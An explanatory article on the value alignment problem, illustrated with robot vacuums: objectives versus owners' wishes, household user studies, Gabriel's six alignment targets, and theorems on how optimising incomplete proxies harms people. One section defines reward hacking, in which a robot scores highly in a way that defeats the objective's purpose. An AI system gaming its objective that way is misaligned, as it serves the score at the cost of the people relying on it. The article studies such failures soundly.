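# The value matching problem in single-purpose service robots: the gap between specified objectives and what people want

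## Single-purpose robots, their objectives and their users' wishes

The value matching problem, which most of the literature calls value alignment, is the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people want when it can act only on what someone has specified. Household robots that do a single job, such as vacuuming a floor or making coffee, show the problem on a small scale. The buyer of a robot vacuum wants it to clean the floors without damaging the phone charger or waking the baby. An engineer who has never seen the home has turned only some of these wishes into numbers or rules. When the others matter, the robot can run exactly as designed and still leave the household worse off.

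*World Robotics* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics, takes its definitions from the vocabulary standard ISO 8373:2021. The standard defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them, and a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment. A single-purpose service robot is built for one such task. This category fits the federation's classification of household machines fairly well, since indoor floor cleaning, window cleaning and gardening each have a separate class. Because a robot must have some autonomy, an arm that a person steers from another room counts only as a "robotic device". The person steering it can notice a mess on the carpet and stop.

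Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to the federation's latest announcement, which LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The figure comes from a sample of 238 service robot suppliers, is not projected to the whole industry, and counts sales rather than robots in use. Most of these robots do housework. IDC (2026) put 2025 shipments of cleaning robots alone at 32.72 million, with vacuums the largest segment. Figures for use are harder to find. One manufacturer, Roborock (2026), claims to serve more than 22 million households, but it also sells cordless vacuums and washer-dryers. It is safe to say that tens of millions of homes have a robot, but any more exact number would be a guess.

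### From a wish to a behaviour

Take one floor-cleaning robot. Its owner's true preferences are everything the owner wants from the cleaning, whether or not anyone has written it down. The robot's objective is the formal statement of what it is to achieve, against which its software scores possible actions. Engineers call the objective a reward function when it takes the form of a rule that gives a number to each state or action. Suppose the designer awards one point for each gram of dust that reaches the bin and subtracts a tenth of a point for each minute of running:

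score = grams of dust − 0.1 × minutes

Grams of dust are a proxy for what the owner cares about. A sensor can measure the weight of the bin, but not whether the living room is pleasant to sit in.

Optimisation is the search for the behaviour that scores highest. Suppose a route through the hall and kitchen would collect 40 grams of dust in 50 minutes and score 35, while a longer route that includes the nursery would collect 45 grams in 60 minutes and score 39. The robot takes the longer route, although a child is asleep in the nursery and the owner would readily have given up the extra five grams to avoid the noise. The robot calculated both scores correctly, but the scoring doesn't account for noise.

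In practice the robot has no exact figures in advance for the dust in a room, so it uses averages. A rug with an even chance of holding 10 grams or 2 grams counts as 6. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, describes the standard aim of AI this way, as maximising the expected value of a given utility function, reward function or goal. The essay adds that improving a machine's ability to make decisions does not necessarily make the decisions better; here, a faster planner would find the nursery route sooner.

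Different people translate an owner's wish several times before the robot acts on it. The owner may want the home fit for guests by six o'clock, and compresses that wish into an instruction, often a single tap in a phone app. The instruction leaves out much of the wish because people do not state what they take for granted. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, gives the example of self-driving cars in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). People would say they want such a car to avoid collisions, but a car that does little else drives slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In an interview with Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the general point that what people ask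 for is only evidence of what they want.

A designer turned the instruction "clean" into a software objective long before the owner touched the app. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, points out that guidelines for AI tend to describe values in unspecific language, so developers have to interpret them in each case and may do so inconsistently. One vacuum maker could measure floor area covered while another measures dust, and each could defend the choice.

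A robot's behaviour can depart from its objective because sensors misread and wheels slip. The search for high-scoring behaviour may also find a way of scoring that nobody intended. The worst case is reward hacking, in which the robot gets a high score in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Even when the objective matches the user's wish and the robot follows it correctly, the match can be lost because the wish changes. Quanta Magazine reports that Russell counts this among the main difficulties, since preferences change over a lifetime and also from hour to hour with mood and circumstances. The tap that meant "clean everything" on Monday may mean "clean everything except the room with the jigsaw on the floor" on Tuesday.

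### What steers the robot

Some robots have no internal objective. Conn's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum from the American company iRobot. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the robot only executes a procedure that they expect to work most of the time. For example, it might drive forward until its bumper touches something, turn, drive on, and return to the dock when the battery runs low. No step refers to cleanliness or compares outcomes. The goal exists in the designers' heads, and when the result is bad, it is because they wrongly predicted what the homes where the robot would be used would be like.

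A robot that plans contains an objective. It generates candidate routes on its map, scores them against that objective and drives the best one. A robot that uses reinforcement learning tries out various behaviours, and those that raise the reward become more likely. In both designs, the engineer specifies what earns a high score, and the software finds out how to achieve it. Such robots can therefore cope with a room nobody programmed them for, but an omission in the score can also lead to behaviour that the engineer never chose.

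Some robots are steered by a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. The software passes the model a camera image and a request such as "clean the kitchen but leave the dog's bed alone", and the model's output selects the next action. The request takes the place of a scoring formula written for the task, and its effect depends on what the model learned in training. That training can supply common sense about dogs and their beds that an engineer would not have thought to specify. The drawback is that there is no formula to inspect when the robot does something odd.

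Robot vacuums on sale today mostly combine fixed rules with planning. Early machines relied on simple infrared or ultrasonic sensors and basic gyroscope navigation, while newer ones use laser ranging and cameras to map the home and plan a path through it, according to MarketPublishers' *Global AI Robot Vacuum Cleaner Market*, a vendor's summary and so a weak source. The $1,200 Roomba Max 875 lifts and covers its mop before it drives over carpet (Davis, 2026, *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models*). This behaviour needs only a fixed rule to lift the mop when there is carpet.

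One robot in Dyson's September 2026 range comes closer to having an objective: it spots a stain and cleans it repeatedly until it has gone, according to Wilmot (2026), in *Dyson just launched three robot vacuums at once*. The robot can only check whether its sensors still register a stain, which is a proxy for whether the stain has gone. If the sensors registered a permanent dark knot in a floorboard as a stain, the robot would keep cleaning it, which the owner wouldn't want, unless the designers had also limited the number of attempts.

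It is hard to tell whether any household robot on sale lets a vision-language model choose its actions, because makers and market analysts use "AI" for nearly everything. The MarketPublishers definition, for example, groups computer vision, "semantic understanding" and adaptive decision-making together. Evidence from humanoid robots does not settle the question either. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, and the federation's announcement in LiveNews.co.nz describes most current uses as specialised and often dependent on a remote human operator.

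### One mess on the carpet, three possible faults

Conn gives a hypothetical example in which a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet and a robot vacuum smears it all over the living room while cleaning. The example is useful because the same ruined carpet can have quite different causes.

The robot may have failed to detect the mess. Its camera registers a dark patch, and the software classifies the patch as part of the carpet's pattern. Even an enormous penalty in the objective for spreading filth would make no difference, because the software hasn't identified any filth. Better sensors or more training pictures would fix this.

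The robot may also lack skill. The software identifies the mess correctly and plots a detour, but the robot's turning circle is too wide for the gap beside the sofa, and a wheel goes through the edge of the mess. Fixing this requires changes to the robot's mechanics or its steering software.

The objective itself is wrong if the robot identifies the mess and could easily drive round it, but drives through it because the score counts floor area covered and does not penalize smears. Only this case is misspecification in the strict sense, a difference between the objective given and the true preferences it was meant to express. Better sensors and finer steering would not help, because they would let the robot cover the soiled patch of carpet more reliably.

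One way to distinguish a misspecified objective from a failure of perception or skill is to imagine the same robot with perfect sensors and perfect control. If the smearing stops, the objective was not the cause. Another is to score the outcome using the true facts about the room. An adequate objective gives the ruined carpet a terrible score, while a misspecified one gives it a good score. An owner who finds the mess afterwards cannot run either test, so a complaint about a smeared floor is, on its own, poor evidence that the objective was wrong.

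Errors of perception and errors of value are harder to separate than this suggests, because perception is rarely certain. Suppose a skipped patch of floor causes the owner 1 unit of annoyance and a smeared mess causes 500. If the software estimates the probability of a mess as p, driving on causes 500p units on average and going round causes 1, so the robot should go round whenever p is above 1/500, or 0.2%. If the designer had rated a smear at only 5 units, the robot would drive on until the probability passed 20%, so it would drive over a patch with a 10% estimated probability of being a mess. The error would be in the designer's rating, since the camera did well enough, but the owner would say that the robot failed to see the mess.

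Self-driving cars can show the same ambiguity. Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid a moving object, such as a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The article treats this as a car doing what its programmers told it to do, which would mean the instruction was too broad. But if the software misclassified the bag as a solid object, the fault was in the car's perception and the instruction was fine, and a driver behind the car could not tell which explanation was correct.

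By this standard, the Roomba in the original example is not misaligned, because it has no objective that could be wrong. It followed a procedure in a situation its designers had not provided for. Conn then gives a purer case of misalignment, a thought experiment about a domestic robot of the late 2020s. The owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner, there is no meat in the house, and the robot cooks the cat. The robot can perceive the cat and has the skills the recipe requires, but its objective has no term for the cat's worth to the family.

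### Midas, Wiener and the name of the problem

The idea is much older than robots. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and family turn to gold too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, sums up his real wish as being rich. The myth differs from the case of a robot vacuum in one respect, which is that Midas worded his own wish, whereas a stranger chose the wording for the vacuum's owner.

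Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the old stories to warn about automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. His industrial example is a single-purpose machine, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener attributes such results to incomplete communication between two "agencies essentially foreign to each other" about the purpose they are supposed to share. He concludes that people had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

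Wiener considered this danger greatest when a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time. A robot vacuum cleaner is slow and weak, and anyone in the room can pick it up. But people often run these machines while they are out, when nobody is there to notice a problem and intervene.

Russell coined, or at least popularized, the problem's modern name. One of his slide decks puts Wiener's warning beside the story of King Midas under the heading "Value misalignment". Russell (2014) sums up the same stories in *Of myths and moonshine*: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In January 2017, Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* credited Russell with the term "Value Alignment Problem" and described it as already in common use at conferences. The 2025 review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*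 defines value alignment broadly as the challenge of making sure that artificial agents acting on their own in society behave in keeping with people and their values.

Much of the writing on the value matching problem concerns machines far more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner, and some of it concerns risks to human survival. The essay on Edge also raises those risks, but gives a "much more immediate reason" for the research: household robots and self-driving cars will have to share many of the values of the people around them.

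## What people want from a cleaning robot in practice

Researchers have studied robot vacuums in a few dozen homes, and their findings help test guesses about what owners want. Owners care about dust, but many of their complaints are about other things. The samples are small, and some include only people who already liked the idea of a robot, so the studies are better evidence of what some owners want than of how common those wants are.

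### Robot vacuums in real homes

In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave a Roomba to each of nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, with 30 occupants in total, and followed them for six months in 2011. The households kept cleaning diaries, gave interviews and rated the robot at five points in the study. By the end, three households used it routinely, four used it occasionally, and two had stopped using it. None of the occasional users would have bought one, though all wanted to keep the free one. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for usefulness was 4.9 before anyone had seen the robot, 5.2 after the first run and 4.2 after six months.

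In *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*, Vaussard, Fink and colleagues drew on the same nine households and added laboratory tests of seven robot models. In a mock two-room flat, even the slowest robot that built a map finished about three times as fast as those that moved at random. On smooth concrete, most models picked up about 90% of a mixture of flour, sand and wood shavings, compared with more than 98% for a manual vacuum cleaner. On short-pile carpet, every robot picked up less than 35%.

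The nine households had only the kind of robot that wanders. Eight described its movements as "stupid" and "not understandable". Six did not want to rely on it while they were out, especially with fragile things on the floor, even though its makers intend it to work in an empty home.

Hertzum's *Inferior, yet Transformative* (2024), a three-week diary study that compared robots with three kinds of manual vacuum cleaner, also reports poor cleaning on some floors as a main finding. The robots did worse, or could not clean at all, on seven of nine surfaces, yet they seemed to raise people's standards of cleanliness. Hertzum's *Sustainability at Home* describes what looks like the same study, with 24 participants in France, the Netherlands and Portugal. Only eight of their 36 vacuum cleaners were robots, so the comparison probably depends on very few robots.

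For *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components*, Zengin (2026) interviewed 16 users in Turkey by video in the spring of 2021. All of them had at least six months' experience with a robot, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave up quickly. They described doing a lot of work before each run. Several put the kitchen chairs on the table or cleared away armchairs and coffee tables. One, whose robot could not store a map, used cushions to keep it out of her open-plan living room.

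In *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, Vrain, Bieser and Wilson measured floor cleaning in ten homes in and around Oxford for 30 days without a robot and 30 days with one, then interviewed the occupants again 15 to 18 months later. With the robot, floors were cleaned 32% more often and total cleaning time, including the robot's, rose by 189%. The time people spent cleaning floors fell by 45%, or about 24 minutes a week. At the later interviews it was still 31% lower than before the robot, although that figure relies on people's memory of a single week.

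The 45% figure excludes the work of tidying up beforehand and watching the robot, so the savings look smaller once that work is included. One participant reported spending more than two hours in a week supervising the robot and being on hand to pull rugs out of its rollers. Before the trial, that household had recorded three minutes of floor cleaning a week.

### What owners care about besides dust

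A recent mid-range robot records quite a lot about its work. The one in the Oxford trial logged when it ran and for how long, and occupants could use its app to follow its route or look up an error. The table compares what people in the studies wanted with this kind of data. Its last column is inferred from the features that owners and researchers mention, since none of the studies inspected the robots' software.

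| What owners care about | An example from the studies | Does a typical robot measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A family ran the robot downstairs at night, and it woke the parents upstairs (Fink and colleagues) | No. It has no reading of who can hear it |
| Timing | Some households ran it after meals or as they left home (Fink and colleagues) | In part. It has a clock and a schedule, but cannot tell whether the moment suits anyone |
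| Rescues | Beds, radiators and C-shaped table legs trapped robots (Zengin) | In part. It reports that it is stuck, but not how much trouble the rescue was |
| Preparation | An Oxford participant felt that extra tidying had used up all the time saved (Vrain and colleagues) | No. The work is over before the run starts |
| Furniture and carpets | A woman kept the robot off her Persian carpets for fear of marks (Fink and colleagues) | In part. The bumper registers contact, but not damage |
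| Privacy | Some people found a machine that moved around by itself intrusive (Fink and colleagues) | No |
| Appearance | Four households hid the robot in a closet or under a bed (Vaussard and colleagues) | No |
| Electricity | Most households unplugged the charging station between runs (Vaussard and colleagues) | In part. It tracks its battery, but not what the charger draws from the wall |

Of the things owners want, not having to rescue the robot is the one it comes closest to measuring, but the measurement leaves out what matters to the owner. The software records getting stuck under the bed as one error. Because of this problem, one of Zengin's participants never ran the robot while away from home, although being able to do so had been much of the reason for having it.

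There is little evidence on privacy. The Lausanne complaint was about a machine roaming the rooms, and the robots in that study did not map the home. Owners of newer models with cameras may worry about where the pictures go, but these studies barely cover that.

Some of these wishes conflict. The Lausanne households unplugged their chargers to save electricity, and a fully charged robot sitting on its base did draw between 3.2 and 8.1 watts in the laboratory. But a robot with a flat battery cannot start a scheduled run, so saving electricity got in the way of automatic cleaning.

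Owners also weigh these things differently. The woman of 71 liked the noise because she could hear that the robot was working. Fink and colleagues sorted their households into four types, from "spartan" cleaners, who barely notice dirt, to "manic" ones, who clean almost obsessively. A spartan cleaner who had vacuumed once a month ended up running the robot daily, while a household that already vacuumed every day tried it a few times and then refused to use it. Vaussard and colleagues suggest that manic cleaners need a less autonomous robot because they want to control how the cleaning is done. A designer who penalized the robot by a fixed amount for each decibel, or rewarded it for each decision it made by itself, would please some of these people and annoy others.

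### People adapt to the robot

Besides moving chairs, some of Zengin's participants altered their homes to suit the robot. One had a carpenter change the legs of the bed so the robot would fit underneath. Another broke out the bathroom threshold and learned only afterwards that shops sell ramps. A third folded the carpet fringes under and glued them down. The participant who could not run the robot while away, and whose rugs tangled in its brush, still called it the best household item they had ever bought.

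That praise is probably sincere, but it is weak evidence that the robot matched what its owner originally wanted. An owner might want clean floors, fringed rugs and no daily chores. A year later she has clean floors and plain rugs, lifts six chairs every morning, and gives the robot five stars. Her rating reflects how well the robot suits her current home and wishes, but not that the match is partly due to adjustments she made herself.

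Owners' standards also change. One Oxford participant started cleaning skirting boards while the robot ran, because the cleaner floors made the stairs look dirty. Nicholls and Strengers (2019), in *Robotic vacuum cleaners save energy?*, also link robot vacuums to rising standards of cleanliness in Australian homes. Higher standards can make an owner less satisfied with a floor that is cleaner than before, so ratings can understate as well as overstate how well a robot cleans.

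Expectations may have a similar effect. In Lausanne, the people who later adopted the robot had the lowest average expectations before they saw it, at 4.5 out of 7, and those who later rejected it had the highest, at 5.7. Only two households rejected it, so this could be chance. If it isn't, a low rating may reflect an owner's high expectations more than the robot's poor performance.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) discusses a much graver version of the problem, called adaptive preferences. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had few opportunities and become reconciled to their deprivation. They may want less because they believe they are entitled to no more. For the same reason, a robot owner's contentment after giving up a fringed rug does not show that they got what they wanted, although the loss is no injustice.

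Some owners benefited from adapting their homes to the robot. The 71-year-old had kept stacks of magazines in her living room for more than two years. She moved them because she felt sorry for the robot when it bumped into them, and was then glad of the space. A family with four children finally bought covers for cables that had long annoyed the mother. But the owner who built the barricade of cushions said she would not change her decoration for the robot.

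Giving up a robot is also weak evidence of a mismatch. By the later interviews in Oxford, nine of the ten households owned a robot, and three of those were not using it because of building work, a house move or a malfunction. Asking people beforehand what they want and then checking whether they got it is more informative. The nine Lausanne households had hoped the robot would make their homes cleaner and save them some time. Six did not find it useful, because they did not feel it had done either.

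### One robot, several people

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. Several people usually live with a robot vacuum, and they disagree about it. In the Lausanne diaries, women accounted for 67% of the robot's use but rated it less useful than men did, at 4.4 against 5.2. With 15 raters, the difference was not statistically significant, but the comments were consistent with it. Men who thought the robot intelligent mentioned that it could detect stairs and recharge itself, while women pointed out that it left dirt behind. A maker who surveyed only the person who installed the app might well get only the views of the household's gadget enthusiast.

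Some disagreements are about the home itself. A person living alone could remove a carpet that caused problems, but in a shared home everyone had to agree to remove it. Pregnancy changed what people wanted in three of the Turkish households. Two couples bought a robot when the cleaning fell to the husband, and a participant in the third household preferred that the robot not clean the living room because she could not keep lifting the coffee table.

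Guests have an interest too. Five of the Lausanne households showed the robot off to visitors. The others put it out of sight, and one mother said that a vacuum cleaner beside the dinner table "looks too much like work". The researchers interviewed only the people who lived there, so the preferences of guests and neighbours are unknown.

Manufacturers want to sell robots, and what sells may differ from what people later wish they had. Hertzum's participants gave 65 reasons for choosing their robotic and manual vacuum cleaners. They mentioned brand and price nine times each and suction power eight times, but noise only once. A manufacturer who follows these answers will compete on suction. Across the seven robots that Vaussard and colleagues tested, noise rose by about 0.64 decibels with each extra watt of power. The extra power helped in cracks and, to some extent, on carpet, but made no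 visible difference on smooth concrete. An owner with bare floors could end up with a louder robot that cleaned no better. Seven old models are too little evidence that the trade-off still holds, but it shows how a company can disappoint users by giving buyers what they asked for.

### Six meanings of "clean the living room"

Even a person who lives alone can want several things at once. Gabriel distinguishes six things that a machine could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed (or ideal) preferences, interests and values. He is mainly concerned with systems far more powerful than a vacuum cleaner, but a hypothetical evening at home is enough to show how the six differ.

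At ten at night, an owner taps "clean the living room". The owner expects friends for breakfast and hasn't read their message that they can't come before noon. A child's half-finished toy-brick castle stands on the rug. The owner has asthma, which dust makes worse, and usually stops the robot after 15 minutes. A neighbour who has to get up at five is asleep in the flat below.

A robot that follows **instructions** does literally what the owner asked, so it covers the whole floor, including the part where the castle stands. Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that nobody wants a robot to be this literal.

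If the robot follows **expressed intentions**, it makes the room presentable for breakfast, as the owner meant, and leaves the castle alone. Understanding what people mean is hard, and according to Gabriel it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. The intention can also rest on a mistake, as it does here, since nobody is coming for breakfast.

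**Revealed preferences** are those shown by a person's behaviour. Because this owner normally stops the robot after 15 minutes, it cleans for 15 minutes and returns to its dock. But the owner might stop it because they dislike the noise, are impatient or think the floor is clean enough, and the robot cannot tell which from the behaviour alone. A third of the robot runs in the Lausanne diaries lasted no more than 15 minutes. One mother switched the robot off after five minutes in a large living room, carried it to another room and then found that the living room was not completely clean. A robot that inferred from this that she liked five-minute cleans would have concluded the opposite of what she wanted.

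Gabriel defines **informed preferences** as what a person would want if they were rational and informed. An owner who had read the message would prefer the robot to wait until morning. To act on informed preferences, the robot's software has to correct the preferences it observes, and a designer has to decide how. Informed preferences can also be harmful, because a person can pursue a destructive aim rationally.

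The owner's **interests** are whatever is objectively best for them. Someone who knows all about dust and asthma may still like to watch the robot work, but it would be better for their lungs if it ran while they were out. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about the core of well-being, which includes health, security and social relationships. It also includes autonomy, so a robot that overrode its owner to protect their health would serve one interest at the expense of another.

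A robot aligned with **values** does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. If it is wrong to wake the neighbour at ten at night to get a rug slightly cleaner, the robot should stay in its dock, whatever the owner said, meant or would have wanted on reflection.

A serious objection to building machines that satisfy their users' preferences is that doing so may wrong other people, and the case of the neighbour is a mild example. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about how others should behave, and that some preferences are malicious. Someone might schedule the robot for six in the morning because they enjoy waking a flatmate they dislike. A robot that learned this wish and carried it out perfectly would be fully aligned with its user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same concern with the larger-scale example of systems that pursue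 users' "engagement" online while misinformation spreads. It asks whether only the user should count, or whether developers should find ways to take other people's preferences and well-being into account.

In reply, Gabriel keeps people's preferences but limits what they can justify. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else. If the robot followed this principle, its owner would decide which rooms to clean, how often and how thoroughly, and the robot would refuse only when a run would harm another person. The owner's interests alone could not set this limit because, as Gabriel observes, stealing may be in someone's interest even though they are not entitled to do it.

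The reply leaves open who decides what counts as harm. Gabriel treats this as a major difficulty and argues that people with different moral beliefs need a fair way to choose principles they can all endorse. Most buyers of a vacuum cleaner never take part in such a process, so whoever writes the default settings decides. The robot could also be wrong about the facts. If the neighbour is away for the week, refusing to clean at ten protects nobody and irritates the owner. For a robot this limited, a reasonable compromise would be a quiet period at night that the owner can switch off. This needs only a clock and would spare the neighbour in most cases, but it would not protect the flatmate, because the spiteful user could switch it off.

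## How an incomplete objective makes strong optimisation harmful

Even a designer who had interviewed all those households would leave most of their wishes out of the objective. These omissions can cause harm because the things people want compete with each other, as clean floors and quiet did on the route through the nursery. A robot whose score ignores noise gains nothing from noise itself, but it can gain from a noisy route that leaves the floors cleaner.

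Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this problem mathematically and proved when leaving something people value out of the objective must eventually make them worse off. They use "robot" to mean any AI system, and their example is a website that ranks content. The results are theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect in a home.

### More values than the objective mentions

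The person in the model values L attributes of the world, which in a home might include clean floors, quiet, undamaged furniture and free time. True utility measures how well a state of the world satisfies the person's preferences, and it rises whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. The designer can include only J of the L attributes in the objective, where J is smaller than L. The robot's score, or proxy utility, rises with each of those J attributes and does not depend on the rest.

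Under a resource constraint, all attributes draw on a shared budget, and raising any of them uses more of it. Once the budget is used up, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can reach.

The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, reaches the highest score the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it searches, so their results apply to both route planners and reinforcement learners, but not to a robot that stops before reaching that score.

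By Theorem 1, if a robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its minimum in that state. Suppose instead that the robot has settled while quiet, which the objective leaves out, is still slightly above its minimum. The robot could lower quiet a little and use the freed budget for cleaner floors. This would raise the score, which counts clean floors but not quiet, so the robot had not finished optimising.

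Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. An owner who is always out when the robot runs loses very little when it becomes as loud as it can be. Whether people end up worse off depends on how much they lose through the trade-offs.

### Cleanliness against an undisturbed home

Take a home with two attributes, cleanliness c and freedom from disturbance q. The limit on them is c² + q² ≤ 100, neither can go below 0, and true utility is c + q. The objective mentions only c. The home starts at c = 5 and q = 8.66, which uses the whole budget because 25 + 75 = 100. As the robot raises c, the most q that the budget still allows goes down:

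| Cleanliness c (the robot's score) | Undisturbed home q | True utility c + q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The owner gains at first because a dirty floor can be made cleaner with little disturbance. Raising c from 5 to 6 lowers q by only 0.66, but raising it from 9.9 to 10 lowers q by 1.41, which is a lot of disturbance for a difference that hardly anyone would see. The robot's score keeps rising past 7.07, the point where the robot should stop.

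Early success is therefore poor evidence that the objective is right. An engineer who tested the robot between c = 5 and c = 7 would see both the score and the owner's satisfaction rise. A robot with the correct objective, c + q, would have behaved the same way up to c = 7.07. Even at c = 8.66, a before-and-after survey would show the owner no worse off, although utility has been falling since c = 7.07. If the home had instead started at c = 8 and q = 6, every step the robot took would have made the owner worse off.

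Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website has the same kind of limit with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement into the proxy because these are easier to measure than well-being. The site starts with high diversity and well-being. Optimising the proxy raises true utility for a while, but utility then levels off and drops below where it began. The same eventually happens with each of the six possible pairs of attributes.

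### How far the loss can go

In the cleaning example, the owner never ends up with less than 10, because q cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 covers the case where an omitted attribute can fall much further.

The theorem places a joint condition on the person's preferences and the resource constraint. For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which here means that the set includes its own edges and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any state far enough out in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, since each further gram of dust is worth less to the owner, or is harder to collect, than the one before.

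Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, when the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective of the kind in their model can become arbitrarily harmful. For any level of utility and any omitted attribute, full optimisation will eventually reduce the person's utility to that level or below, provided the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. They also prove the converse, that if the condition does not hold, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective and some way of optimising it.

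The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. A state is tolerable if its utility is at least the chosen level. The tolerable states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest score among them. Lowering the omitted attribute a little further from that state, and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, produces a state that scores higher than every tolerable state and so cannot be tolerable. A robot that keeps raising its score must eventually exceed the highest tolerable score, and from then on its owner's utility is below the chosen level.

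The limit c² + q² ≤ 100 fits the model only while c and q are both 0 or more, so it cannot illustrate this. Suppose instead that q covers damage to belongings as well as noise, that it can go far below 0, and that its highest possible value within the budget is 10 − c²/20. True utility is 13.75 at c = 5 and peaks at 15 when c = 10. It then falls to 10 at c = 20, −5 at c = 30 and −30 at c = 40. The robot keeps raising c until q reaches its floor. With the same objective, the owner ends up with a true utility of 10 if that floor is −10, and −30 if it is −70.

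### Why a weak robot does limited harm

How low an omitted attribute can go depends on what the robot can do. A robot vacuum can wake people, scratch a table leg, damage a cable or smear a mess across a carpet, but it cannot sell furniture or buy supplies. Its few possible actions therefore limit the loss.

A weak robot with an incomplete objective can still benefit its owner. If the battery in the table's example home runs out before the robot can push q below 6, the robot stops at c = 8, where utility is 14, and the owner is better off than at the start. With a larger battery that lets q fall to 4.36, utility ends at 13.36 and the owner is worse off than at the start. The owner breaks even if q falls to 5. An engineer would probably record the larger battery as an improvement because it raises the robot's own score.

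Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which an AI system scores outcomes by a rule that contains only limited information about what its designer wants. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. Their example is a humanoid robot driven by an untrained neural network, which will most likely fall over and lie there. They also prove that some intermediate amount of optimisation can do better than none, even when the objective contains very little information, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". In the cleaning example, the right amount is whatever stops the robot at c = 7.07. But a designer can't find that point without knowing something about q, which the objective leaves out.

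The proof that extreme competence leads to disaster depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A relaxed version allows groups of similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent of each other. Homes are more regular than that, since someone who dislikes a scratched table will probably also dislike a scratched chair.

Limited harm can still be serious. A robot that drags a cable into a heater could burn down the house, a loss that is finite in the model but very large to the family. The limit also depends on the hardware. If the robot had an arm for picking things up and still scored one point per gram of dust, it could put a dusty family photograph in the bin.

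### Every attribute, but the wrong weights

One response to Theorem 2 is to include every attribute in the objective. In the two-attribute home this is easy, and an objective of c + q stops the robot in the right place. But the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each attribute. If the designer counts cleanliness double and writes 2c + q, the score is highest at c = 8.94 and q = 4.47, where true utility is 13.42, slightly below the 13.66 the home started with. With 3c + q, true utility ends up at 12.65.

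*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy does harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objects that they consider only proxies that omit some attributes. A proxy might depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people want.

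Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion and worked out what such a proxy can do. They studied the frontier, the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, however bad, some objective rises with every attribute and has its highest score there. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant with a fixed budget and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its objective rises with both, but depending on how they are weighted, the system may still serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

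The result shows that harmful weights exist, but Cross and colleagues note that it does not show they are likely. Estimating their likelihood would require knowing how designers choose weights or how training methods produce them. A robot with all the right attributes and the wrong weights still ends up on the frontier, so it at least wastes nothing.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists studied this problem in contracts long before robot vacuums existed. They call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible circumstance, and they accept that real contracts almost never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to reward functions. The person who writes the objective is like an employer, the robot is like an employee, and the objective is an incomplete contract between them.

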